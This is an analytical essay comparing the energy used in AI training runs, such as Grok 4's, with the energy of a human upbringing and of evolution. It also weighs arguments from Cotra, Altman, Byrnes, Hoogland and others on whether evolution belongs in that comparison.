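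Cotra defined her anchor as the compute training would take with 2020 methods, so a fair comparison should also account for better methods. Alexander uses Epoch AI's data to estimate this improvement at a factor of three a year, whereas Cotra had expected about 1.3. Six years at Alexander's rate gives a factor of roughly 700. A training run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP would then be equivalent to about 4 × 10^30 FLOP with 2020 methods, still more than ten orders of magnitude below 10^41.

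This is well above the 10^28 FLOP of Cotra's lifetime hypothesis and close to the 10^31 of her short-horizon hypothesis. Alexander argues that the short-horizon hypothesis is too low, because models can handle tasks that take people seconds or minutes but do not match people's general ability. He expects the requirement to fall in the range for tasks that take hours to months, which would still be far below the evolution anchor.

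Cotra's forecast, with a central estimate in the 2050s, was wrong about the date, and Alexander attributes most of the error to her underestimating the speed of progress. She expected more computation and better methods together to make training 3.6 times as effective each year, but the actual figure was 10.7. The evolution anchor, her highest, did not cause the error. It and her lowest anchor roughly cancelled out, so removing both would hardly have changed the forecast.

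Faster progress also makes the anchor seem closer than it did in 2020. At a growth rate of 10.7 times a year, the remaining ten orders of magnitude would take about ten years. This estimate relies on the strong assumption that spending, chips and methods will grow without interruption for a decade.

Some people think events have refuted the anchor. One commenter on Erdil's question argued that a theory based on evolution's total computation fails to explain why deep learning works so well, and so deserves no further attention. Erdil replied that the anchor is an upper bound, and that growth of six or seven orders of magnitude in training computation was not strong evidence against a requirement near 10^40 FLOP. He was right that success with far less computation would not contradict an upper bound. But models have since become able to do hours of skilled work, which makes it much harder to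 believe that matching people will take ten billion times more computation.

Today's AI models learned mostly from text that people wrote, and their designers chose the architecture rather than evolving it. Their success is good evidence that engineers can avoid repeating evolution, but it is little help in estimating how much energy repeating it would take.

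## Setting the figure beside a training run

Sam Altman compared the energy used to train AI models and humans in February 2026, when Anant Goenka of The Indian Express interviewed him at a summit in India. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman's AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* reports that Goenka brought up claims that one ChatGPT query uses as much energy as several phone charges. Altman answered that people unfairly compare the energy of training an AI model with the energy a person uses to answer one question, according to Outlook Business's *Sam Altman argues AI training is energy-efficient*. He said training a human also takes 20 years of life and "all of the food you eat during that time", as well as the evolution of "the 100 billion people that have ever lived", who had learned to avoid predators and worked out science.

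Altman said the fair comparison was between the energy a trained ChatGPT uses to answer a question and the energy a person uses to answer it, which leaves out training on both sides. He thought AI had "probably" already caught up by that measure. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that he also accepted that AI's total energy use was a fair concern, and said the world needed to move quickly to nuclear, wind or solar power. Tom's Hardware's *AI energy efficiency comparisons 'unfair' bleats Sam Altman* (2026) misread him as saying that AI had caught up once human evolution was included.

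We can roughly check his claim against published estimates of the energy used per answer. Altman's figure, from June 2025, was 0.34 watt-hours (Wh). *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) gives a higher figure that includes a share of the energy used to develop the model. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* covers longer exchanges, with about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) in the question and as many in the answer. We calculated the last column.

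| Answer | Energy | Time a 20-watt brain could run on it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT query, by Altman's figure | 0.34 Wh | 1 minute |
| Free chatbot, 100-word prompt | 0.6 Wh | 2 minutes |
| Claude 4 Opus, longer exchange | 5–6 Wh | 15–18 minutes |
| DeepSeek V3.2, longer exchange | 23 Wh | 70 minutes |

A thousand tokens is about 750 words, which could easily take a person an hour to write, so Altman's claim is plausible for that kind of work, but it fails for questions a person can answer in a few seconds.

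### The responses

Matteo Wong made the fullest case against Altman in an essay for The Atlantic, which Kritik Bakis republished as *Sam Altman Is Losing His Grip on Humanity* (2026). Wong thought a brain uses much less energy than even an efficient model does on simple queries, and this is correct for quick answers. He also argued that the real worry about AI's energy use is climate change, which comes from modern industry and its gas turbines, not from the evolution of humans and other animals. This is a good objection to any comparison made purely in joules, because animals return carbon to the air that plants recently took from it, while a gas turbine adds carbon that had been underground for millions of years.

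Wong's main complaint, which no energy estimate can settle, was that the comparison puts people and machines on equal terms. He noted that Altman had said almost the same thing to Forbes India, and that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had likened AI training to human evolution and everyday learning a week earlier. Sridhar Vembu, chief scientist at the software company Zoho, also said he did not want to see technology equated with human beings.

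Tom's Hardware pointed out that people designed computers, so if human evolution counts towards the energy it took to produce a person, it should arguably count towards AI too.

### How much energy one run uses

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 310 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of electricity. A gigawatt-hour is a billion watt-hours, or 3.6 × 10^12 joules, so this is 1.1 × 10^15 joules. The calculation runs:

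- xAI used the equivalent of one H100, a chip made by Nvidia, for 246 million hours. At the chip's maximum power of 700 watts, that is 172 GWh.
- Other computing hardware, such as network switches, multiplies the total by 2.03, to 350 GWh.
- Cooling and power conversion multiply it by 1.2, to 420 GWh.
- Average power during training is about three-quarters of the peak, which leaves 315 GWh, or 310 in Epoch AI's rounding.

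The chip-hours are the weakest input. Epoch AI estimated them from what was known about the earlier Grok 3 and from xAI's public statements, which are often vague. As a partial check, the AI Index puts the run's emissions at 72,816 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with Epoch AI's 154,000. If both assumed the same emissions per unit of electricity, the lower figure would imply about 150 GWh. This twofold difference hardly affects a comparison with evolution.

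The largest runs of late 2026 have probably used more energy than Grok 4 did in 2025, but leading developers no longer publish the details needed to check. There are three ways to extrapolate:

- Ostrovsky reports that the power needed to train a frontier model has roughly doubled every year. If runs take as long as before, that gives about 600 GWh for mid-2026.
- Vladimir Nesov, in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, puts the pretraining of the largest 2026 models at about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, or 2.6 times Grok 4's total. At Grok 4's energy per FLOP, this would take about 800 GWh.
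- The earlier extrapolation of 5 × 10^27 FLOP for the end of 2026 would take about 3,100 GWh.

The last two figures are probably too high for the computation they assume, because newer chips perform more computation per joule. A late-2026 run may therefore use two to ten times as much energy as Grok 4's training run. The ratios here use Grok 4 because its energy estimate is the best documented of any run near that size.

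The figures for older models are very different. Foxxe Labs, a small firm, collected figures of 1.3 GWh for GPT-3 (2020) and 21.6 GWh for Llama 3.1 405B (2024). The energy used in "training an AI" can therefore differ by a factor of 240 depending on the model.

### Evolution in training runs

The next table divides the total for each accounting boundary by 1.1 × 10^15 joules. The totals for sunlight and photosynthesis cover only the last 600 million years, to match the period for nervous systems. Starting from the origin of life would make the sunlight total about six times larger and the photosynthesis total about four times larger. The last two totals count whole bodies, at 98 watts for a human.

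| Boundary | Energy (joules) | Training runs like Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight absorbed by Earth | 2 × 10^33 | 2 × 10^18 |
| All photosynthesis | 1.5 × 10^30 | 1.3 × 10^15 |
| All nervous systems | 10^28 | 9 × 10^12 |
| All humans who have lived | 1.1 × 10^22 | 10 million |
| Ancestral line | 8 × 10^20 | 700,000 |

Every total is far larger than the energy used in one training run. Even the low end of the range for nervous systems, 10^27 joules, equals about 900 billion runs, so the doubts about copepods and ancient seas don't affect which is larger.

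A single training run uses little energy compared with the whole AI industry. The AI Index puts the power capacity of the world's AI data centres at 29.6 billion watts, which would come to 9.3 × 10^17 joules a year if they ran at full power. At that rate, they would take about 10 billion years to use as much energy as nervous systems have used. They would take 12,000 years to match the energy in the food eaten by all humans who have ever lived, and less than 900 years to match the ancestral line. If AI's power use kept doubling every year, all these times would be far shorter.

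### Evolution's energy per person

The evolution that Altman said it took "to produce you" also produced everyone else, so assigning the whole total to each person would count the same energy many times. PRB puts the number of people ever born at 117 billion, and dividing the total by that number gives each person an equal share. The shares are in megawatt-hours (MWh, a thousandth of a gigawatt-hour) and terawatt-hours (TWh, a thousand gigawatt-hours).

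| Boundary | Share per person | Compared with one training run |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight absorbed by Earth | 5 million TWh | 18 million times as much |
| All photosynthesis | 3,600 TWh | 11,000 times as much |
| All nervous systems | 24 TWh | 77 times as much |
| All humans who have lived | 27 MWh | 1/11,000 as much |
| Ancestral line | 1.9 MWh | 1/165,000 as much |

A person who uses 98 watts for 20 years needs about 17 MWh of food energy. This is slightly too high for an upbringing, because small children eat less. The energy used in one training run would feed about 18,000 people from birth to age 20.

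Altman's boundary, which includes all humans who have lived, adds very little to the human side. By Fabiano and Clare's count, those people have lived a total of 3.7 trillion years, or an average of 32 years for each of the 117 billion. At 98 watts, that comes to 27 MWh per person, which is the energy in the food an average person eats in a lifetime. Adding it to the 20 years of food counts some of the same food twice and gives 44 MWh, and a training run still uses about 7,000 times as much.

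The ancestral line adds even less, about two years' worth of food. If Winfield's population estimates were a hundred times too low, each person's share would rise to 190 MWh, still about 1/1,600 of the energy used in a training run.

Producing a human took more energy than training Grok 4 only if the estimate counts other animals, including fish, insects and worms. A person's share of the energy used by all nervous systems is 24 TWh, with a plausible range of about 2 to 70 TWh, or 8 to 230 training runs. The simpler total of 6 × 10^27 joules would give 14 TWh per person.

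The share per person depends on who is counted. Dividing the total among the roughly 8 billion people alive today, rather than everyone ever born, would give about 350 TWh each, and every future birth makes everyone's share slightly smaller. Both figures assign the whole total to humans, although the same evolution produced every other living animal with a nervous system.

If the human figure is a share, the AI figure should be one too. Foxxe Labs points out that a developer trains a model once, and the energy used is spread over every answer the model gives. If 100 million people used a model that took 310 GWh to train, each person's share would be 3.1 kWh, about the energy in the food they eat in 32 hours.

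### Matching the two sides

Several other mismatches can distort the comparison, even after the boundary is settled.

**Food and electricity.** Food is a fuel, and a body turns much of its energy into heat. Electricity is what remains after a similar loss at the power plant. Grok 4's power came mainly from gas turbines, according to Epoch AI, and turbines typically turn between a third and a half of the energy in gas into electricity. The run therefore needed something like 600 to 900 GWh of gas. That much fuel energy would cover roughly 36,000 to 54,000 upbringings, two to three times as many as when only the electricity is counted.

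Food is also only a small part of the energy used to raise someone in a rich country. Epoch AI's figures for the United States work out to 81 MWh per person per year, counting all fuel and electricity. Twenty years at that rate is about 1,600 MWh, nearly a hundred times the energy in the food. The gas used to power the training run would cover only about 400 to 600 such upbringings. The 81 MWh is an average over the whole economy, including industry and transport, so it is a rough guide to what one child uses.

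**Brains and bodies.** Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI*, write that brains learn and adapt over a lifetime on orders of magnitude less energy than large AI models use. This is true whether one counts the brain or the whole body, and the chips or the whole data centre, but the size of the gap varies. A brain uses 3.5 MWh in 20 years, about a fifth of what the body uses. Similarly, a data centre's chips use less than half of its power. By Epoch AI's method, training Grok 4 used about 130 GWh in the chips alone. The table shows how many people could grow to the age of 20 on the energy of that training run.

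| | Brain only | Whole body |
|---|---|---|
| Chips only | 37,000 | 7,500 |
| Whole data centre | 88,000 | 18,000 |

Comparing chips with brains and comparing the data centre with bodies give answers within about a factor of two of each other. Comparing chips with bodies, or the data centre with brains, can change the answer by a factor of 12. The estimate for evolution also depends on whether it counts nervous systems or whole animals. If nervous systems used 10^28 joules and take 5% of an animal's energy, whole animals used about 2 × 10^29 joules.

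The 310 GWh for Grok 4 covers only the run that produced the finished model. In Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, "training compute" likewise excludes experiments. But Ostrovsky shows that final runs take less than a quarter of research computing at OpenAI and at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. If the same was true at xAI, developing Grok 4 would have taken at least 1,200 GWh.

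This mismatch matters most for the total that covers all nervous systems. That total includes every side branch, so it corresponds to a whole research programme, including the failed experiments. The ancestral line alone is closer to a single successful run and the earlier models it built on.

A developer's spending gives a rough estimate of the energy its whole programme uses. OpenAI's projected spending on computing for research was about $9 billion in 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost $490 million. If a dollar buys the same amount of energy in each case, $9 billion would pay for about 18 such runs, or 5.7 TWh. OpenAI's entire stock of chips had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Running at full power for a year, the chips would use 17 TWh, but that includes answering users' questions as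 well as research. A person's 24 TWh share of the energy used by all nervous systems equals 77 runs like Grok 4, or about four years of OpenAI's research at 5.7 TWh a year.

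## Whether evolution belongs in the comparison

If evolution belongs in the comparison, the human side includes each person's share of the energy used by all nervous systems, which equals 77 training runs like Grok 4's. If it doesn't, the comparison is with the food for one person's upbringing, and one training run uses as much energy as about 18,000 upbringings. People disagree about including evolution mostly because some think it was part of the brain's training, while others think it only produced a brain that could learn.

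### The case for counting it

Language models train on trillions of tokens, while no person ever sees trillions of words. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (February 2026), Amodei explained this difference to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel by pointing out that a model starts from random settings, while a human brain starts with its regions already connected to particular inputs and outputs.

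Patel says in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (October 2025) that Meta's Llama 3 trained on about 15 trillion tokens. That is roughly 11 trillion words. By our calculation, a person who took in one word every waking second for 20 years would get 420 million words, and Llama 3 trained on about 27,000 times as many. Children also learn from what they see, hear and touch, so counting words exaggerates the difference, but this sensory input probably doesn't explain all of it.

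Some of the best evidence for inherited ability comes from other animals. Zador notes that a colt can walk within hours of birth and that spiders hatch ready to hunt, before experience could have taught them. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and complexity. When mothers of one species raise pups of another, the pups still dig like their biological parents.

Humans seem to inherit a head start on learning more than finished skills. Babies can tell faces apart soon after birth, but they have to learn which face belongs to whom. Zador thinks inherited brain structure may speed up language learning in the same way. He argues that training an artificial network has to do the work of both evolution and learning, so "supervised learning", in which a network learns from labelled examples, could just as accurately be called "supervised evolution". If he is right,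 comparing a model's whole training with one childhood leaves out what evolution contributed to the child's learning.

Jesse Hoogland made a much bolder version of this argument in 2022, when he wrote that "training the brain is called evolution". He calculated as follows:

- GPT-3 performs about 10^12 FLOP/s when it runs, roughly as much as a bee's brain by Cotra's estimates.
- Social insects evolved about 150 million years ago, which he converted into 10^38 to 10^44 FLOP of evolution.
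- Training GPT-3 took about 10^23.5 FLOP.

Hoogland concluded that evolution was 15 to 22 orders of magnitude less efficient than AI training, and that no objection could explain a gap of more than 15. His figures actually give 14.5 to 20.5, a small error in such a rough estimate. He treated the gap in computation as a gap in energy too, because he thought people and computers get about the same amount of computation per joule after counting the energy lost between sunlight and food.

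The weak part is Hoogland's comparison of evolution's whole search for the design of a bee's brain with a single GPT-3 training run. GPT-3's engineers had a design, which came from another search, before that run began.

Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI might resemble the brain, replied that one lifetime is a much better match for a training run than evolution is. At 10^15 FLOP/s, a brain performs 10^24 FLOP in a billion seconds, or about 32 years. Training GPT-3 took about a third of that, so Hoogland's gap disappears. Hoogland answered that Cotra's lifetime anchor was still four or five orders of magnitude above GPT-3's training. But that anchor, 10^28 FLOP, is an estimate of what a machine would need, 10,000 times what the brain performs.

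Newer models look less economical by Byrnes's measure. Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP is equal to 500 human lifetimes.

### The genome as program code

Byrnes had already set out his view in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), where AGI means artificial general intelligence. He matched the stages of human development with those of an AI that plays Pac-Man:

| Human | AI |
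|---|---|
| Genome | Program code for training and running the player |
| Learning within a lifetime | Training the player |
| How an adult thinks and acts | The trained player |

The comparison has no row for evolution because the engineers who wrote the code did the equivalent work. Byrnes compared this with how engineers developed machines with flapping wings. They studied animals and aerodynamics, then built and tested designs, rather than searching through generations of random body plans.

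He also had a reason to expect people to design learning methods by hand. Automated search works best for programs that need little computation to run and are too complicated for anyone to write, such as those that recognise objects in photographs. Learning methods take a lot of computation to run but rest on fairly simple principles, such as that something seen once will probably turn up again. If each trial of a new method took months, programmers would study the results and improve the method themselves instead of waiting for a blind search.

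On this view, evolution's energy should be compared with the energy used in AI research. The researchers' food is a small part of that. By our calculation, 10,000 researchers at 98 watts each would use 3.1 × 10^14 joules (86 GWh) in ten years, a little over a quarter of the energy used in Grok 4's training run. The computers that run their experiments use far more, perhaps 5.7 TWh a year at OpenAI alone, but even that is negligible compared with evolution's 10^28 joules.

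One part of Byrnes's prediction about how people would build AGI looks weaker now. He doubted that a search would produce a system that starts out knowing a great deal and can also keep learning without further training. He called this doubt the weakest part of his argument and accepted that the comparison with evolution would plausibly hold if such a system appeared.

Today's models have moved in that direction. Amodei told Patel that models learn very well from material they receive while running, up to about a million tokens. This learning doesn't change the model's weights, its adjustable internal numbers, so it isn't the open-ended learning Byrnes had in mind. But engineers still write the code that does the training, so the first row of his table remains a good match.

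### Views in between

Amodei placed pretraining "somewhere between the process of humans learning and the process of human evolution", and suggested the same for reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model learns from rewards. He offered this as a possible way to think about the puzzle and said he didn't know the full answer.

Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, considers pretraining closer to evolution. He told Patel that he calls it "crappy evolution", a practical way to give a model enough built-in knowledge and ability for other training to work. But he was wary of comparing models with animals, and prefers to call models "ghosts", because animals evolved while models learn by imitating what people have put on the internet.

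Patel objected that evolution gives people a way to acquire knowledge, while pretraining supplies the knowledge itself. Karpathy thought the objection was fair. In his view, pretraining has two separate effects: a model absorbs facts, and it develops internal procedures for learning and solving problems. He suspects that absorbing so many facts holds models back.

Only the second of these resembles what Patel thinks evolution did, and nobody knows how much of a training run's energy goes into it. Neither Amodei nor Karpathy was discussing energy, and an intermediate position doesn't settle the comparison, because the result depends on what fraction of a person's share of evolution's energy should count. At 10%, the counted energy still equals nearly eight training runs, but below about 1.3% it is less than one.

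### How much a genome can hold

The genome is the only biological route by which the results of evolution reach a child's brain, apart from chemicals and cell structures in the egg, so its size limits how much the child can inherit. It has about 3.1 billion DNA bases. Each base is one of four kinds, so recording it takes two bits, and the whole genome takes 6.2 × 10^9 bits, or 775 megabytes. Zador rounds this limit up to a gigabyte. Patel gives three gigabytes, probably because he counted each base as a byte, which is eight bits.

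The human genome probably holds much less information than its maximum of two bits per letter. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) report in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* that less than 15% of the genome is under detectable selection. Even in that part, many different sequences would work equally well, so the average letter carries less than two bits. The rest of the genome might still hold a good deal of information spread thinly over many sites.

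The table compares these amounts. We calculated the sizes from the sources' figures, with 16 bits for each of Llama's weights.

| | Size | Compared with the genome's limit |
|---|---|---|
| Human genome, at most | 775 MB | 1 |
| Part under detectable selection, at most | 116 MB | 0.15 |
| Weights of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 | 140 GB | 180 |
| A full list of the brain's connections | 460,000 GB | 600,000 |

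The last row comes from Zador. Picking out one neuron among 10^11 takes 37 bits, and a human brain has at least 10^14 synapses, so listing their targets would take at least 3.7 × 10^15 bits. The same method gives about 58,000 bits for the nematode *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses. The human genome is therefore too small to specify every connection in the brain, although the worm's genome can specify all of its own.

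Byrnes used this mismatch to argue that people learn almost all their knowledge during their lives. He later added a correction because a count of synapses doesn't show how much information they store. For example, 100 trillion synapses in a perfectly regular grid would store none. He thought his conclusion would hold even under very cautious assumptions.

Zador points out that one rule, that each neuron connects to its four nearest neighbours, is enough to wire a grid of any number of neurons. So although the genome is too small to list every connection in the brain, it could still encode a great deal of structure. Byrnes is convincing about facts, since nobody inherits the vocabulary of French or the rules of chess, but less convincing if his claim extends to everything useful about the brain's wiring.

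### How fast selection adds information

Biologists have also tried to estimate how quickly selection can add information to a genome. One bit of information rules out half of a set of equally likely possibilities. If half of all offspring die before they breed, selection seems able to rule out about half the variants in each generation, and so to gain one bit. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* gives one bit per generation as the maximum for a mammal species.

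Robert Worden had reached an even lower figure in 1995, typically a small fraction of a bit per generation for any one part of an organism. David MacKay disagreed. His model gave about one bit per generation when mutation produces all the variation, but about √G bits when sexual reproduction mixes the parents' genes, where G is the size of the genome in bits. If G is 100 million, that is 10,000 bits. Worden replied that MacKay's result requires each gene to add its own fixed amount to fitness, which he considered unrealistic for any living thing.

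Hledík and colleagues proved a more general limit. They measured information by how much selection changes the probabilities of different evolutionary outcomes, compared with what chance and mutation alone would produce. If selection completely determines *n* letters of DNA, for example, it has added 2*n* bits. Their limit is:

ΔD ≤ k × N × C

Here ΔD is the information gained in one generation, N is the population size, and C measures how much individuals differ in reproductive success. The factor k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 for sexual reproduction if selection acts on both parents.

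Earlier limits left out population size because they were derived for strong selection. Strong selection makes a variant spread quickly, but the information gained depends on whether the variant eventually spreads, so much of the difference in reproductive success adds no information. Weak selection on many genes at once accumulates information far more efficiently. In one simulation, Hledík and colleagues used 40 individuals with 1,000 genes each. Every gene had two variants, and selection slightly favoured one of them. A single gene held less than a tenth of a bit, but together the genes held 88 bits.

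Under favourable conditions, with a population of 10,000, k = 2 and C = 0.03, selection could add up to 600 bits per generation. At that rate, it would add about a tenth of the human genome's capacity in a million generations. Hledík and colleagues doubt that human ancestors gained information this fast, because some of the selection was probably strong and some probably reversed direction later.

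We can apply these rates to the six million years since the human and chimpanzee lines separated, which is 400,000 generations of 15 years. Selection could have added 50 kilobytes at one bit per generation, or 30 megabytes at 600 bits. Either amount has to cover every inherited change that selection made, including upright walking and resistance to disease. The instructions that turned an ape's brain into a human one would therefore take up far less space than a large model's weights.

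### Joules per inherited bit

Dividing the energy by the information gives a striking ratio. Our own arithmetic runs:

- For all nervous systems, 10^28 joules ÷ 6.2 × 10^9 bits = 1.6 × 10^18 joules per bit. This is slightly more energy than humanity used in an average day of 2010.
- For brains and nerves in the ancestral line, 6 × 10^19 joules ÷ 6.2 × 10^9 bits = about 10^10 joules per bit.
- Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights of 16 bits, or 6.5 × 10^12 bits. Training took 21.6 GWh, or 7.8 × 10^13 joules, which is 12 joules per bit.

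These ratios do not show that AI training is 17 orders of magnitude more efficient than evolution. The first ratio attributes the energy that went into all animal genomes to just one. Much of that genome is unrelated to the brain, and parts of it are older than neurons. All three ratios also use storage capacity, which overstates the useful information in both genomes and weights.

Energy doesn't determine how fast a genome gains information. The limit that Hledík and colleagues proved on this rate depends on population size and differences in reproductive success, and doesn't include energy. A population of 10,000 humans and one of 10,000 nematodes could have the same limit. One human uses about 4.7 × 10^10 joules in a 15-year generation, while a soil nematode with a one-week generation uses about 0.002 joules. The human population would therefore use about 20 trillion times as much energy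 per generation for the same maximum gain.

The number of bits is also a poor measure of how useful they are or how hard they were to find. The combination of a six-digit lock contains only about 20 bits, but finding it by trial and error can take a million attempts. Similarly, a small genome could be the result of a very long search.

A small genome can also encode a very good way of learning. Zador gives the example of telling a computer to find the network that plays Go as well as possible, given the rules. The instruction is short, but following it can produce an excellent player.

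The genome's limited size may even be an advantage. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* argues that specifying a brain's wiring in a small genome favours simple circuits that an animal can reuse and adapt when its surroundings change. Zador points out that the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times the size of a human's. Human genomes could therefore have been much larger.

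This is a good reply to anyone who thinks evolution can't have contributed much because the genome is small. But it also supports Byrnes's table, since a genome that supplies a learning method and some starting structure has much the same role as program code. Evolution can help explain why children need less data than models do, but the energy it spent is still better compared with the energy used for research and design than with that of a single training run.

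### Evolution on both sides

AI models learn from text written by people with evolved brains. Anyone who includes evolution's energy in the human total therefore has a reason to include it in the AI total as well.

Suppose evolution used an amount of energy E. Raising a person to age 20 then takes E plus about 17 MWh of food, and training Grok 4 takes E plus 310 GWh of electricity. The difference is about 310 GWh however large E is, but the ratio approaches 1 as E grows. If E is 10^28 joules, the two totals differ by only about one part in nine trillion. Adding evolution to both sides makes the training run look insignificant, even though it still uses the same amount of electricity.

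The best reply is that a model inherits much less from evolution than a person does. It learns from people's writing but doesn't inherit their genes, and writing conveys little about how to walk or catch a ball. Zador quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who thought such skills rest on a billion years of experience encoded in the brain, and abstract thought is a thin and recent addition. Some AI systems, such as the programs that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against themselves, have also relied much less on human examples.

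That may justify attributing less of evolution's energy to AI than to a person, but it doesn't justify attributing none, because people also wrote those programs and invented the games. The case for sharing the energy between AI and people is strongest for accumulated knowledge. Altman included all the people who had ever lived partly because they worked out science, but models learn that science from the same books and papers as students.

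### The other species

The energy that led to the human brain also led to octopuses, crows and wasps. Dividing that energy among them is like dividing a sheep's feed between its wool and its meat. No measurement can show how much of the feed went into the wool, so any division depends on a rule somebody chose.

One possible rule counts only the extra energy that nervous systems used because humans evolved. For most of human history, this extra energy was close to zero. Plant growth limits how much animals can eat, so if humans had never existed, other animals would probably have eaten most of the same food. Before farming, human brains used at most about 0.02% as much power as wild animals' nervous systems use today.

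Someone who wants to count all the energy evolution used can reply that the total for a search should include its failures, just as an oil company includes dry wells in the cost of finding oil.

But the same reasoning also assigns all 10^28 joules to octopuses and every other species with neurons. Each figure could describe the search that led to one species, but adding them would count the same energy repeatedly. The 10^28 joules are therefore better understood as the energy used by the search than as the energy used to produce humans.

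### Energy already spent

The energy evolution spent producing the human brain is the same whether someone chooses a person or a machine today, so it is irrelevant to that choice.

This rule also applies to AI. When someone is deciding whether to ask Grok 4 a question, the 310 GWh for training it has already been used, but the electricity for the next training run has not.

The rule also excludes most of the food from the human side of the comparison. A commenter on Hoogland's article argued that comparing a model with one person unfairly favors humans, because it takes many students to produce one expert. MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, can reach the level of a Go champion in a single training run and keep that ability indefinitely. A human champion remains at that level for perhaps five or ten years and comes from at least tens of thousands of children in full-time Go schools,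 nearly all of whom never reach it.

By our calculation, feeding 20,000 such students until the age of 20 takes 340 GWh, slightly more than training Grok 4. But they would have eaten about as much if they had studied something else. Their food is part of the energy of producing a champion only in the sense that evolution's energy is part of producing a person. Both were necessary, but the decision to train a champion barely changed how much the students ate.

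The best argument for counting past energy is that it can be evidence of how hard something is to produce. If a company spends ten years looking for a drug, its rivals learn something about how hard the drug is to find, even though they don't bear the company's costs. Forecasters use evolution in this way when they ask how much computation might be enough to produce intelligence. Their reasoning does not depend on anyone using 10^28 joules again, and it does not add to the energy an individual person uses.

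### Which questions the figure can help with

Evolution's total energy use is irrelevant to how much energy it takes to produce one more trained mind. An educated adult can't be copied, so each additional one requires another upbringing, but only the energy of that upbringing. A new model requires another training run, but a copy of an existing model requires only the electricity to run it.

The energy estimate is relevant to how hard it is to discover intelligence, because discovery involves a whole search, including its failures. Even for that question, the estimate is more useful as a generous upper bound than as a prediction.

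Evolution matters when comparing how efficiently people and models learn, because what a child inherits can help explain why people need so little data. But the energy evolution spent doesn't show how large that head start is. A fairer test would compare the two after both have acquired their general abilities. For example, researchers could give an adult and a trained model the same unfamiliar manual, then measure how much practice and energy each needs to do the job well.

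The energy that nervous systems used during evolution, whether 10^27 or 10^29 joules, has no bearing on AI's environmental burden. That burden depends on how much electricity data centres use, how power companies generate it, and what water and materials the centres need.
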